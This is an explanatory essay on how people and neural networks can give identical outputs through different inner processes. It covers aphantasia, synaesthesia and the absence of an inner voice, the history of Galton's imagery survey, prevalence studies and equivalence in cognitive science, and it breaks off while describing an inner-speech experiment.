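# Hidden differences in inner processing behind shared words and identical outputs

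## Outputs, processes, experiences and reports

People differ in what goes on inside them when they recall a room or add two numbers, and much of this variation never shows. Two people may describe their thinking in the same words and reach the same answers even though their inner processing, meaning whatever happens between a question and a response, is different. Two artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI models, can also give identical answers but compute them in different ways.

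Much of the human evidence concerns three conditions. Aphantasia is the absence, or near absence, of voluntary visual mental images. Anendophasia, which Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) studied in experiments, is the absence of an experienced inner voice. In synaesthesia, one experience regularly and involuntarily triggers an unrelated extra one, such as a colour for each letter of the alphabet.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both say "I can picture my breakfast table", an example from a survey by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. When Ana says it, she has an experience something like seeing the table, with a blue cup and light falling on the butter dish. This is mental imagery, which Monzel, Digard and Zeman (2026), in *The diversity of consciousness*, describe as an experience resembling perception with nothing there to perceive. Ben has no such experience. He knows that the cup was blue and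 stood to the left of the plate, and he has always taken "picture" to mean knowing such things. As Phillips (2025) explains in *Aphantasia reimagined*, the standard questionnaire on visual imagery asks people to rate their images on a five-point scale. The lowest point, which fits Ben, is no image at all, where "you only 'know' that you are thinking of the object".

Ben may never come across that box outside a psychology study. *Hidden Differences in Phenomenal Experience* (Lupyan, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who can see things in their mind's eye and people who can't both tend to assume that everyone is like them. Neither group therefore has much reason to ask others about it.

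### Four things that can differ separately

When asked which side of the plate the cup was on, Ana and Ben both answer "left". That answer is the output. The process is the procedure that produced it, whether or not they noticed it. The experience is what it was like for them while the process happened, if it was like anything. The report is what they then say about their own process or experience, such as "I just looked" or "I just knew". A report is also an output, but an unusual one because it can be false about the person who gives it.

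If Ben now ticks the bottom box on the questionnaire and Ana ticks the top one, their reports differ. It is still unclear what else differs, particularly if they then do equally well at tasks that seem to need imagery, as people with and without aphantasia often do. Phillips reviews four existing explanations of that pattern, and each locates the difference between Ana and Ben in a different place.

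| Explanation | Process | Experience | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiosyncratic reporting | Alike | Alike | Differs, because Ben uses the words or the scale in his own way |
| Faulty introspection | Alike | Alike | Differs, because Ben misjudges his own experience |
| Unconscious imagery | Alike, at least in large part | Differs | Differs, and Ben is right |
| No imagery, other strategies | Differs | Differs | Differs, and Ben is right |

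Phillips accepts none of the four explanations and argues for a fifth, in which Ben lacks images of how objects look but keeps a sense of where things are. Here, the differences between the explanations in the table matter more than which one is correct. "Ben has no images" is a claim about experience, and "Ben works out the answer by another route" is a claim about processing, so each needs separate evidence.

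The gap is clearest in the explanation from unconscious imagery, which holds that Ben's brain builds something with the properties of a visual image but that no experience comes with it. Researchers disagree about whether this ever happens. Monzel and colleagues relay one proposal for what would count as evidence. The brain activity should occur in the visual system, differ between an imagined apple and an imagined banana, and resemble the activity of seeing an apple. Activity that met these criteria would be good evidence about Ben's processing, but it would not settle whether he had told the truth about his experience, and he may well have.

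Processing can also be elaborate when people experience almost none of it. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gives the sentences "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it" and "John gave the book to Fred because he wanted to read it". Readers take "he" to be John in the first and Fred in the second. To do this, they have to draw inferences from what books are for and who has a book after it is given away, but they normally don't notice any inference. If two readers used quite different procedures, neither could tell the other, because neither would have anything to describe.

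### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call sameness of output weak equivalence, and sameness of both output and process strong equivalence. In Pylyshyn's usage, a theory that accounts only for a person's input-output behaviour is weakly equivalent to that person. A theory meant to be strongly equivalent also gives the algorithm the person uses to get from input to output. The terms apply to any two systems, whether people or programs.

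The distinction between weak and strong equivalence matches one the vision scientist David Marr drew between levels of explanation. An explanation of a cash register can cover what it computes (the sum of the prices), how it computes it (which numerals and steps it uses), and which physical parts carry out the computation. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same thing and strongly equivalent if they also compute it in the same way. Their physical parts may differ in either case.

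Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* uses the 1960s program ELIZA to show that weak equivalence, or matching outputs, does not require similar inner processing. ELIZA imitated a therapist by fitting the user's sentences into ready-made templates. Its author deliberately built no understanding of language into it, yet some users were hard to convince that they had not been talking to a person.

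Pylyshyn's full standard requires two systems to share both a procedure and an architecture, meaning the set of basic operations that make up the procedure. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, think this asks too much when one system is a brain and the other a computer. They rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and keep "strong equivalence" for a looser match between features of the activity, such as trial and revision. Their objection is weaker for comparisons between two people, or between two networks of one design, because the basic operations are roughly the same in both. The open question is then whether the procedure is the same.

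### Two ways of adding

A woman who has memorised a 90 × 90 table of every sum of two two-digit numbers can add 47 and 38 by going to row 47, column 38, and reading off 85. A man who adds in columns takes 7 + 8 = 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then takes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and also gets 85. Their answers agree over the whole table, so the two are weakly equivalent there, but they are not strongly equivalent because they use different procedures.

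Their speed, their errors and their responses to new cases would reveal the difference. The man has an extra step whenever there is a carry, so 47 + 38 should take him a little longer than 41 + 38, while the woman looks up both sums the same way. If he forgets to carry in 47 + 38, he says 75, which is ten too low, whereas if she slips to a neighbouring row or column, she is likely to say 84 or 86. If he has learned that 7 + 8 is 14, he gets 180 of the 8,100 sums wrong, because the mistake affects every sum with a 7 above an 8 in either column. One wrong cell in her table affects only one sum. He can use the same method for 123 + 45, but her table has no row for 123.

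Psychologists have used timing this way on people. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, saw one more letter, and pressed a button to show whether it belonged to the set. Everyone can do this, and we can learn almost nothing about how they do it from the answers alone. But response times rose in a straight line with the number of letters in memory, as they would if people checked the letters one at a time. If people stopped once they found a match, they would check only about half the list on average when the letter was there, so the line for "yes" answers should be half as steep as the line for "no". Sternberg found that the two lines were equally steep. People seemed to check the whole list even after finding a match, though they didn't feel they were searching at all. Pylyshyn adds that the full facts are messier and that disagreements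 persist, so the experiment is better taken as an illustration of the method than as a settled account of memory.

A claim of weak equivalence needs a stated range of inputs. The woman and the man agree on two-digit sums but differ on three-digit ones. One can in principle compare every output over a finite range, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree over an infinite one, as *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) explains. The paper gives two programs that return 181 for any input number. One searches through thousands of values for whole numbers that satisfy 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds, while the other just returns 181.

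Calling two procedures the same also requires stating a level of detail. The man's column method uses a small memorised table for single digits, so at that level he and the woman both look things up. Sohail and Ali consider two programs that test whether a² + b² equals c², one squaring a first and the other squaring b first. A computer runs different instructions for each, yet few people would call them different methods. Some arguments over whether two systems "really" work differently are about how small a difference should count.

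### Weights, activations, seeds, checkpoints and instances

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each step, or unit, multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed while it is in use. The numbers that the units compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input.

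A tiny network can find the distance between two numbers x and y using two inner units. One unit computes x − y and the other computes y − x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two results. For x = 5 and y = 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. If the two units are swapped, along with their connections, the activations become 0 and 2, but the output is still 2.

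Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, use swaps of this kind to illustrate a formal definition of behavioural equivalence. In this definition, θ is a complete setting of a network's weights and β(θ) is the input-output behaviour it produces. Two settings θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent when β(θ) = β(θ′). Many settings can share one behaviour, and for a large network the number of possible swaps alone is enormous.

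A swap only relabels the parts of the same calculation. A network with just one inner unit can find the distance by different steps. The unit computes x − y and replaces a negative result with zero. The output step doubles that number, subtracts x and adds y. For 5 and 3 this gives 4 − 5 + 3 = 2, and it gives the right distance for every other pair as well. Different weights do not by themselves show a different strategy, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether large trained networks differ in more than labelling.

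The weights of a real network are set by training, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of this process, such as the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so a single run can produce many checkpoints. An instance is one running copy of a model. A thousand people talking to the same chatbot at once may be using many instances, all with the same weights. Their activations differ because the conversations do, and their answers to the same question can also differ because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

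The four-way distinction also applies to models, but the same weights produce a model's answers and its reports. A model's answer is its output, and the calculation that runs through its activations is its process. If it then writes "I added the units and carried the one", that sentence is a report, which may or may not describe what the network did. Pylyshyn warns of a similar problem in people, who sometimes describe what they think they were doing instead of what they were doing when they think aloud while solving a problem. Researchers can compare two models' computations without answering the separate question of whether any experience goes with them.

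### Measuring how much an observation tells

Some observations separate two hypotheses well and others hardly at all. The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates them. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose a stranger is either a column adder or a table user, and an observer asks for 47 + 38. In this invented example, either kind of person says 85 with probability 0.95. A column adder says 75, the result of forgetting to carry, with probability 0.04, and a table user says 75 with probability 0.005. If the stranger says 85, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and the observer has learned nothing about the method. If the stranger says 75, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.005 = 8 in favour of column addition. An observer who began with even odds should now put the odds of column addition at eight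 to one, or a probability of about 89%. One who began at eight to one against column addition should now consider the two methods equally likely.

Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so a hundred correct answers with a ratio of 1 each still give a combined ratio of 1. A long run of such agreement can make an observer feel sure that two people think alike without providing any evidence that they do.

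The same arithmetic applies to Ana and Ben. Suppose 95 in 100 people with imagery would say "I can picture my breakfast table", and 90 in 100 people without it would say so too, but mean something else by it. The ratio is about 1.06, so hearing the sentence raises the probability that the speaker has imagery from 50% to about 51%. A question that the two groups would answer differently is more informative. If 60 in 100 people without imagery would choose "you only know" when offered that option, and 2 in 100 people with imagery would, the ratio is 30 in favor of the speaker having no imagery.

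## How people without mental images went unnoticed

Galton began asking people about their breakfast tables in the 1870s, and he expected everyone to have a picture to describe. He published the questions in *Statistics of Mental Imagery* (1880). He asked people to think of the table as they had sat down to it that morning and to "consider carefully the picture that rises before your mind's eye". He then asked whether the image was dim or fairly clear, whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were well defined at the same time, and whether the colours of the china, toast, mustard, meat and parsley were distinct and natural.

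Francis Galton began his survey of mental imagery with scientists because he thought they would give the most accurate answers. To his astonishment, most of them told him that they knew nothing of mental imagery and thought him fanciful for supposing the term described anything real. One correspondent objected that the questions assumed he had a "mind's eye" and images for it to see. He wrote that he could call his memory of a scene a mental image only as a figure of speech, since he no more saw it than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles that he can recite when pressed.

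People Galton met in general society answered quite differently. Many men, even more women, and many boys and girls told him that they habitually saw mental images that were distinct and full of colour. When Galton pretended not to believe them, they described their images in minute detail and seemed surprised that he hesitated to believe them. He felt he would have talked the same way if he were describing a scene in front of him to a blind man who doubted that anyone could see.

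Until Galton asked, neither group knew the other existed. Like Ben, the scientists had always interpreted talk of the mind's eye in a way that fit their own experience.

### A hundred replies in order

Galton then sent his questions to more people and ranked the replies of 100 men from the most vivid imagery to the least. At least half of the men were distinguished in science or other intellectual work. Galton had no unit for measuring vividness, so he used only the order of the replies. He could treat the middle reply as typical of the group, just as the middle man in a line arranged by height is of medium height.

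The man ranked first called his image "brilliant, distinct, never blotchy". Number 12 could see his table as well as if it stood before him. Number 50, a physiologist, put the brightness at one-half to two-thirds of the original and found one or two objects much clearer than the rest. From about number 95 down, the men denied almost outright that they had images. Number 98 remembered how furniture looks in a room, but his ideas felt like "the symbols of facts" rather than pictures. Number 100 wrote: "I recollect the breakfast table, but do not see it."

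People with weak imagery could still describe scenes in detail. Number 89 had only a dim and indistinct image of the breakfast table, but he listed split herrings, broiled chickens, bacon, rolls, light-coloured marmalade and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers, and he knew where everyone had sat. Galton wrote that men who said they had no mental pictures could still "give life-like descriptions of what they have seen", and could even become painters good enough for the Royal Academy. Number 95, who reported no power of visualising, had studied people and places and drawn them days or weeks later, correcting his drawings by trial and error. Galton guessed that some other faculty, probably connected with movement, replaced the missing images.

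This remark largely explains why nobody had noticed the difference. If people with and without images describe a breakfast equally well, the description is little help in telling which group a person belongs to (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The hundred replies may also understate how many men lacked images, since Galton knew some who said they had none and did not bother to reply.

### Two corrections to Galton

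In the same year, the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain replied that Galton had found nothing new. In a passage that Phillips quotes, Bain wrote that "the existence of such variations has been known at all times". He did find it "startling and paradoxical" that people without images could do things that seemed to need them. Bain was probably right that everyone knew some people remember scenes better than others. But that doesn't suggest that some people have no mental images at all, and Galton's scientists had plainly not known that others did have them.

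The other correction is to Galton's claim that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation". He thought people who spend their lives on abstract ideas lose their mental images through disuse. His own data are much less clear. He also collected answers from 172 boys at Charterhouse School and admitted that the men were "not very dissimilar" to them.

Burbridge (1994), in *Galton's 100*, used Galton's papers to calculate that the Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had an average rank between 58.8 and 68.2. If they had been no different from the other men, it would have been about 50.5. Galton counted 19 Fellows, and the average for 19 randomly chosen men would typically differ from 50.5 by about six places. The Fellows tended towards fainter imagery, but they were far from lacking images as a group. Galton's cousin Charles Darwin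 reported that he pictured some objects on his table as distinctly as if he had photographs in front of him.

In 2006, Brewer and Schommer-Aikins repeated Galton's survey with professors of physics and chemistry at the University of Illinois, in a study that Schwitzgebel discusses in *Galton's Other Folly* (2011). None of the 35 who sent usable replies reported a complete lack of imagery. The researchers suggest that Galton reached a different conclusion because a few striking early conversations influenced how he read his later data. Their study refutes his claim about scientists but not the individual replies he received, including the one from number 100.

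### A questionnaire with a box for "no image"

People without mental images could report this in response to Galton's first questions only by objecting to them, but later questionnaires included it as an answer option. In 1909 the American psychologist George Betts drew up 150 items, 40 of them visual, covering seven kinds of imagery. Peter Sheehan cut these to 35 in 1967. In 1973 David Marks used four of Sheehan's items in a new 16-item test, the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, or VVIQ. More than a million people have since taken it online, according to Phillips. Despite criticism of the test, *Reimagining the vividness of visual imagery questionnaire as a single item screener* (Monzel, Pickering and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the gold standard for identifying aphantasia.

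People taking the VVIQ imagine four scenes, including a rising sun, a shop front, and a friend they see often. They rate how vividly they picture four details of each scene, such as the exact contour of the friend's face or the colours of some familiar clothes. Ratings run from 1, the bottom box that Ben ticked, to 5, for an image as vivid as normal vision. A "vague and dim" image gets a 2. (Marks numbered the scale the other way round, but most researchers now number it as above.) The sixteen ratings add up to a score between 16 and 80.

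By 1973 at the latest, psychologists therefore had a tool that could find people without mental images, and many used it. Few took an interest in the people at the bottom of the scale. Bill Faw, an American psychologist who had no waking images himself, was an exception. In 2009 he reported that between 2.1% and 2.7% of 2,500 people had none, but he gave no details of his methods.

### A patient, a magazine article and a name

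Interest in the subject revived in 2010, when the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues described MX, a 65-year-old retired surveyor who could no longer summon mental images after a procedure on his coronary arteries. Keogh, Pearson and Zeman (2021) report in *Aphantasia* that MX had relished his imagery and used it in his work. After the procedure, he no longer entered a visual world when he read novels. He could still say whether grass or a pine tree is the darker green, but he "just knew" the answer without picturing either.

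MX could compare his present state with his memory of having images, but someone who has never had them cannot, and has no reason to see a doctor. This may be why neurologists had been recording cases of lost imagery since the 1880s while hardly anyone studied its lifelong absence. In 1883 the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, who knew of Galton's work, described a patient who had lost the ability to form images.

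After the science magazine *Discover* ran an article about MX, more than twenty readers wrote to the researchers to say they recognised themselves in it, except that they had been like this all their lives. Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015), in *Lives without imagery*, reported on 21 of them and proposed the name aphantasia, from *phantasia*, Aristotle's word for the power that presents images to us. Earlier writers on lost imagery had used terms such as "visual irreminiscence" and "defective revisualisation".

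Most of the 21 realised in their teens or twenties, through a conversation or something they read, that other people's mind's eye involved an experience rather like seeing. Seventeen had images in their dreams, so most of the group knew what an image was like but had still not realised that other people could call one up while awake. They could correctly say how many windows their home had, and they put this down to "knowledge", "memory" or "subvisual" models.

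These people had selected themselves by writing in, so the group could not be used to estimate how common aphantasia is. Nineteen were men, which Zeman and colleagues thought might only reflect who reads *Discover*.

### One in a hundred, or one in twenty-five

Whether someone counts as aphantasic depends on how much imagery the definition allows. The strictest rule requires a score of 16, meaning "no image at all" for every item. A single "vague and dim" raises the score to 17 and rules the person out. A looser rule accepts scores up to 32, which is what someone who answers "vague and dim" throughout would get. But someone who pictures one scene as vividly as real sight and has no image for the other three would get the same score (4 × 5 + 12 × 1 = 32).

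For *The prevalence of aphantasia (imagery weakness) in the general population*, Dance, Ipser and Simner (2022) tested 1,004 students and online workers. They did not mention imagery when recruiting, so that people with unusual imagery would not be especially likely to volunteer. Wright and colleagues (2024) took the same precaution with 3,049 people of 85 nationalities in *An international estimate of the prevalence of differing visual imagery abilities*, then pooled the results with earlier data. They also review a 2020 study by Zeman's group, whose invitations mentioned imagery, and a 2023 study by Michael Beran and others. *Diversity of aphantasia revealed by multiple assessments of visual imagery* (2023) surveyed another 2,871 people.

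| Study | People | Score of 16 | Score of 16–23 | Score of 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeman's group, 2020 | 1,288 | 0.7% | 2.6% | – |
| Dance and colleagues | 1,004 | 0.8% | – | 3.9% |
| Beran and others, 2023 | 5,010 | – | 1.5% | – |
| *Diversity of aphantasia* | 2,871 | 0.07% | – | 3.7% |
| Wright and colleagues, pooled | 9,063 | 0.9% | – | 4.2% |

The estimates agree closely with the cut-off at 32, but much less at a score of 16, where the lowest figure is based on just two people. By the pooled estimate, about 90 people in a town of 10,000 would report no images at all, and about 420 would report images that are absent or very faint. Wright and colleagues would use the word aphantasia only for the 90 and call the rest hypophantasic. Most of this research counts near absence as aphantasia, and by that definition the best current figure is about 4%.

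Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When Beran and colleagues asked participants to rate their imagery on a single item, 8.9% were classed as aphantasic, about six times as many as by their VVIQ scores. Older data are even harder to interpret. Dance and colleagues calculate that 15.3% of the 143 people Betts tested had absent or dim images. Wright and colleagues, who average his four groups and match his seven-point scale to the modern categories differently, arrive at about 32%.

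### Blake Ross and the beach

At any of these rates, most people must know someone without mental images, and people without them must be surrounded by people who have them. Blake Ross, a software engineer who helped create Firefox, was 30 when he learned that other people have mental images. In *Aphantasia*, Ross (2016) describes following a Facebook link to a *New York Times* article about MX. He was baffled that anyone found MX's loss remarkable, because he hadn't known there was such an ability to lose. He had always thought that "counting sheep" was a metaphor.

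Ross started messaging friends to ask what happened in their minds when they imagined a beach. One replied that he imagined a beach, and then mentioned waves, sand and umbrellas. Ross could have said much the same, since he knows that beaches have sand and water. He learned of the difference only when he asked whether there was really a visual component, and whether it was in colour.

Ross put his question to 74 friends and relatives, and 71 of them described making an image. The other three were his mother and two fellow engineers. Neither he nor his mother had known they had this in common. Even after reading about MX, Ross had at first been sure that the mind's eye was "just a colorful figure of speech". Galton's correspondent had written almost exactly the same thing 136 years earlier.

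Looking back, Ross found clues that he had explained in other ways. He used to worry that he was "doing reading wrong" because he skipped the descriptions in novels. When he tried to invent scenes for fiction, he complained that his brain just didn't work that way. He also has trouble remembering his own past, though he grants that this may be unrelated to aphantasia. His account shows that someone can notice such difficulties for years without suspecting that other people have an experience he lacks, but one account can't settle which of them come from a lack of images.

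### Why the finding of 1880 did not spread

Psychologists never completely forgot Galton's survey. William James relied on it in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890) and reported that his own visual images were very weak. Brewer and Schommer-Aikins found that textbooks had repeated Galton's mistaken claim about scientists for more than a century. Most explanations of why the survey's main finding stayed out of general knowledge are conjecture.

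The decline of introspective psychology is the best documented of them. Galton relied entirely on what people said about their own minds, and in the early twentieth century psychologists argued over such reports. Edward Titchener said he pictured even the notion of meaning, as the blue-grey tip of a scoop. He rejected reports from Oswald Külpe's group in Germany that some thoughts came with no image at all. Schwitzgebel accepts that each man may have been right about himself, but suspects that one of them was mistaken.

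Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only what an observer can see, then dismissed imagery altogether. John Watson called the idea that people see their childhood home in their minds "sheer bunk". Keogh and colleagues argue that this attitude disrupted research on imagery and left doubts about it for decades. But it can't be the whole explanation, because imagery research revived strongly in the 1970s and no one named the lifelong absence of images for another forty years.

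This second delay may have happened partly because researchers were asking different questions. In the 1970s and 1980s, they mainly disputed whether the brain stores images in a form more like pictures or more like language, which they could do without considering people who have no images. Vividness scores also predicted test performance so poorly that most prominent reviewers around 1980 denied any connection between the two. Schwitzgebel concludes from this and other evidence that people's differing reports do not reflect real differences in their imagery. A psychologist who believed this would have had little reason to look for the people who scored 16. This explanation fits the timing, but it is still a guess.

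Keogh and colleagues also point to the lack of a convenient name. A name makes a condition easier to search for, and research on aphantasia grew quickly after 2015. But the readers of *Discover* recognised themselves in a plain description five years before the word existed. By 2015 people could also find one another online, as Ross did when he questioned his friends by chat and text message. It is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to the name and how much to the internet.

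Galton's theory may also have kept some people from noticing that they lacked mental images. He presented the lack of images as something that happens to men who think hard, so a shopkeeper without images who read his work would have had no reason to apply it to himself. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way.

The simplest explanation is that a lack of mental images rarely causes obvious trouble. Dance and colleagues note that people with aphantasia often live full lives without realising they differ from others. Galton's correspondents and Ross are examples.

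Publicity has since led people to overestimate how common aphantasia is. Blazhenkova, Kotov and Kotova (2025), in *How people estimate the prevalence of aphantasia and hyperphantasia in the population*, gave people a description of aphantasia and asked how common it was. Phillips reports that students put it at about a third of the population, roughly eight times the estimate based on the looser cut-off.

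## How synaesthesia and the absence of an inner voice stayed hidden

Synaesthetes have an extra experience, such as a colour for every letter, and usually grow up assuming that everyone has it. People without an inner voice lack something most people have, and assume that talk of one is a figure of speech or a storytelling device.

Synaesthetes' mistaken assumption that other people share their experience is easier to discover, because a child with synaesthesia is likely to mention eventually that Tuesday has a colour. In *A Brief 200-Year History of Synesthesia*, Cytowic quotes a letter from Henry David Thoreau to Ralph Waldo Emerson about Emerson's daughter Ellen. She had asked Thoreau if he didn't use "colored words", and told him that she knew the colours of many words. The question struck Thoreau, who had apparently never heard of coloured words.

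### A condition with several discoverers

The first synaesthete on record is Georg Tobias Ludwig Sachs, who described his own coloured letters, numbers, musical notes and days of the week in a medical dissertation of 1812. He wrote in Latin and did not name the phenomenon. Jewanski, Simner and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of the concept of synesthesia in the nineteenth century*, know of no source on the subject from 1815 to 1847. In 1848 the French physician Charles-Auguste-Édouard Cornaz called synaesthesia hyperchromatopsia, the perception of too many colours, and thought it was an eye condition, the opposite of colour blindness.

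By 1873 almost everyone had forgotten these cases. That year Fidelis Nussbaumer, an Austrian who saw colours when he heard sounds, published a description of himself as the first such person in history, and later writers believed him. An eye doctor struck a tuning fork and looked for changes in Nussbaumer's retina, but found none. The earlier cases came to light again only in 1890. The physiologist Alfred Vulpian had introduced the word "synesthésie" in the 1860s for such things as sneezing in bright sunlight, and it took on its present meaning in 1892.

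### Children who learned to keep quiet

In his 1881 lecture *The Visions of Sane Persons*, Galton described adults who could not think of a number without seeing it in its own fixed place. He called these number forms and thought about 5% of adults had them. Some forms receded into the distance or followed double curves, and a few of his informants made wire models to explain theirs. The forms tended to bend where the counting words change, such as at the start of the teens. Psychologists now call seeing numbers this way sequence-space synaesthesia.

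Some people told Galton that sounds, especially vowels, had colours. They took great trouble to match the exact shade they meant, never settling for just "blue". Hardly any two of them gave the same colour to the same sound.

Galton found that these people had at first imagined that everyone else was like them. Then, as children, they made a chance remark that drew a stare of surprise, ridicule and a sharp scolding. They "never ventured again to allude to their inner world". One correspondent had believed for many years that everyone saw numbers in the same positions. After being rebuked as a child, the correspondent stopped talking about it but still saw the numbers that way, and grew up ashamed and feeling somewhat isolated. The correspondent was over 29 when they learned from one of Galton's lectures that the peculiarity was common.

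Some adults still took their experiences for granted. The author Mary Haweis saw faces in printed words. "Beast" looked something like a gargoyle, and "Blue" blinked and looked silly. She told Galton that a word's expression depended "of course" on the expressions of its letters, and when he quoted her, he broke in to point out how naive the "of course" was.

Galton thought that people with such experiences stay silent wherever public opinion is matter-of-fact, because they don't want to seem fanciful or mad. The letters he received fit this well. But they came from people who remembered a scolding and chose to write about it, so they can't show how many children were scolded or how many never mentioned their colours.

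### Why scientists distrusted the reports

A synaesthete who says that A is red gives a doctor nothing to examine. The neurologist Cytowic traces much of the distrust of such reports to the distinction medicine came to draw between symptoms and signs. Symptoms, such as pain or dizziness, are what a patient reports, and signs, such as inflammation or a punctured eardrum, are what a physician can observe. Synaesthetes had only symptoms, and they disagreed with one another about the colours, which made the colours seem more imagined than perceived.

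At the end of the nineteenth century, poets, composers and spiritualists took up the idea of hidden correspondences between the senses, which Cytowic thinks gave synaesthesia a dubious reputation. Scientific papers on it became much rarer between about 1920 and 1940, when behaviourism was at its height, and interest did not recover strongly until the late 1980s.

Distrust of self-reports outlasted behaviourism, partly because psychologists found that people routinely and sincerely give plausible explanations of their own thoughts and actions that have little to do with the real causes. This finding is a good reason to doubt a synaesthete's explanation of why the letter A looks red to her, but a weaker reason to doubt that it does look red, since then she is only describing her experience.

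Almost anyone can name a colour for the letter A when asked. In 1876 the psychologist Gustav Fechner collected 442 cases of colour associations, mainly for vowels, without separating synaesthetes from other people. If both groups will answer "red", that answer is almost no evidence of synaesthesia, so researchers needed a question that the two groups would answer differently.

### Asking again after a delay

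Researchers can check for synaesthesia with a consistency test. They present a long list of letters, numbers or words and record the colour the participant gives for each. After a delay, often of months, they repeat the list without warning. Control participants, who have no synaesthesia, have to make up their colours the first time. Researchers often give them an advantage by telling them to memorise their answers or by retesting them sooner. If synaesthetes still repeat their earlier answers far more often, ordinary memory is a poor explanation.

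A made-up example shows why a long list helps. Suppose a synaesthete repeats the earlier colour for 90% of letters and a control does so for a third of them. Each repeated colour then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7 in favour of synaesthesia. If the letters were independent, ten repeated colours in a row would have a combined ratio of 2.7¹⁰, or about 20,000. In practice the letters are not quite independent, because a control who made up a rule, such as warm colours for all the vowels, could repeat many colours at once.

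Consistency over time is now one of the defining features of synaesthesia, according to Jewanski and colleagues. A researcher who requires it will miss any synaesthete whose colours change over time. Passing a consistency test also doesn't prove that someone experiences colours, because a man who learned his alphabet from coloured blocks could pass from memory alone.

Colour-interference tests measure whether the colour comes to mind automatically. The participant sees a letter printed in coloured ink and names the ink as fast as possible, ignoring the letter. A synaesthete whose A is red should be slower to name the ink of a green A than of a red one, because she has to say "green" while the letter brings red to mind. The letter should not make someone without synaesthesia slower with one ink than with the other. Synaesthetes typically show this delay, which is hard to fake because a person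 would have to slow down by a fraction of a second on only the right letters.

The man with the coloured blocks might also show some delay. Most readers are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, although they see no red. The delay therefore shows that the link between letter and colour is automatic, but not whether the person sees the colour.

Another test comes closer to that question by hiding a shape among similar characters, such as a triangle of 2s among 5s. If the 2s look red and the 5s green, the triangle may stand out, whereas merely knowing the colours would help much less. Cytowic lists such displays among the techniques that show synaesthesia is perceptually real. He adds that critics accepted this only in the early 2000s, when researchers could also show them brain images.

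Testing also changed the estimates of how common synaesthesia is. In 1881 Eugen Bleuler and Karl Bernhard Lehmann, two medical students in Switzerland, counted 12.8% of 596 people as having it. The accepted figure today is about 4%, which Jewanski and colleagues take from a study by Simner's group. That study tested everyone in its sample, so its result did not depend on who volunteered as a synaesthete. The two figures may differ partly because Bleuler and Lehmann had no retest to separate lasting colours from passing associations. They also saw a continuum between people with and without synaesthesia, so they had to choose where to start counting.

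### Thoughts spoken aloud in films

A child without an inner voice has nothing odd to say about it, so nobody scolds the child for it. The clues all come from other people, and each can be explained without supposing that those people have an inner voice. For example, a film may let the audience hear a character's thoughts as a spoken monologue. A viewer who has never had an inner voice can easily take this for a film convention, like the orchestral music that plays while a character walks alone across a desert, which viewers know the character can't hear.

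BBC Science Focus' *What your life would be like without an inner voice* describes a man named Koski who has no inner voice. When a film voiced a character's thoughts, he "just thought they were doing it for effect", until he learned from an online video that other people have one. He compares his own thoughts to bubbles that rise into his mind and contain concepts, images and feelings, but no words.

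In *What colour do you see?*, Lupyan reports that people with anendophasia commonly assume this. He also reports that 83% of 4,145 people surveyed agreed or strongly agreed that they tend to hear a voice in their "mind's ear" when they read. About 80% agreed that they think about problems in the form of a conversation with themselves, and 85% that they often talk social problems through in their heads. Some of the others hear a voice only in particular situations, such as when they read something difficult. Between 2% and 5% say they never have one.

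Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some people with little or no inner voice describe thinking in pictures, which they translate into words when they need to speak. Others compare their brain to a computer that works well but does not process thoughts verbally. Those who do report something verbal typically call it "words without sound", and it is unclear whether they should answer yes or no when a questionnaire asks about an inner voice.

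People also use themselves as a guide to everyone else. In the experiments by Nedergaard and Lupyan, participants who reported more inner speech gave higher estimates of how many people talk to themselves and hear words while reading. Their estimates of how many people see vivid mental images were not higher, so they were not just giving higher numbers to every question.

### Two groups and four tasks

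Nedergaard and Lupyan wanted to know whether people who give these reports also differ in what they can do. They started with 1,037 students and online workers who had already filled in a questionnaire about their thinking. For its verbal items, people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements about inner speech, such as that they think a problem through by talking to themselves silently. The researchers invited people who averaged 3.5 or less on these items and people who averaged 4.25 or more, and ended up with 46 in the lower group and 47 in the higher. The groups were similar in age, gender and education.

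In the memory task, participants saw five written words, one after another, and then had to type them in the same order. Some lists contained words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "bought", "sort" and "taut". Others contained words that look alike but sound different, such as "rough", "cough" and "dough", and the rest contained words that were not similar in either way. People who silently repeat the words should find this task easier.

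In the rhyme task, participants saw two pictures and judged whether the objects' names rhymed. Some rhyming names had similar spellings, like "sock" and "clock", and some did not, like "drawer" and "door". Everyone could name the objects, but comparing the sounds of two names without speaking seems to require inner speech.

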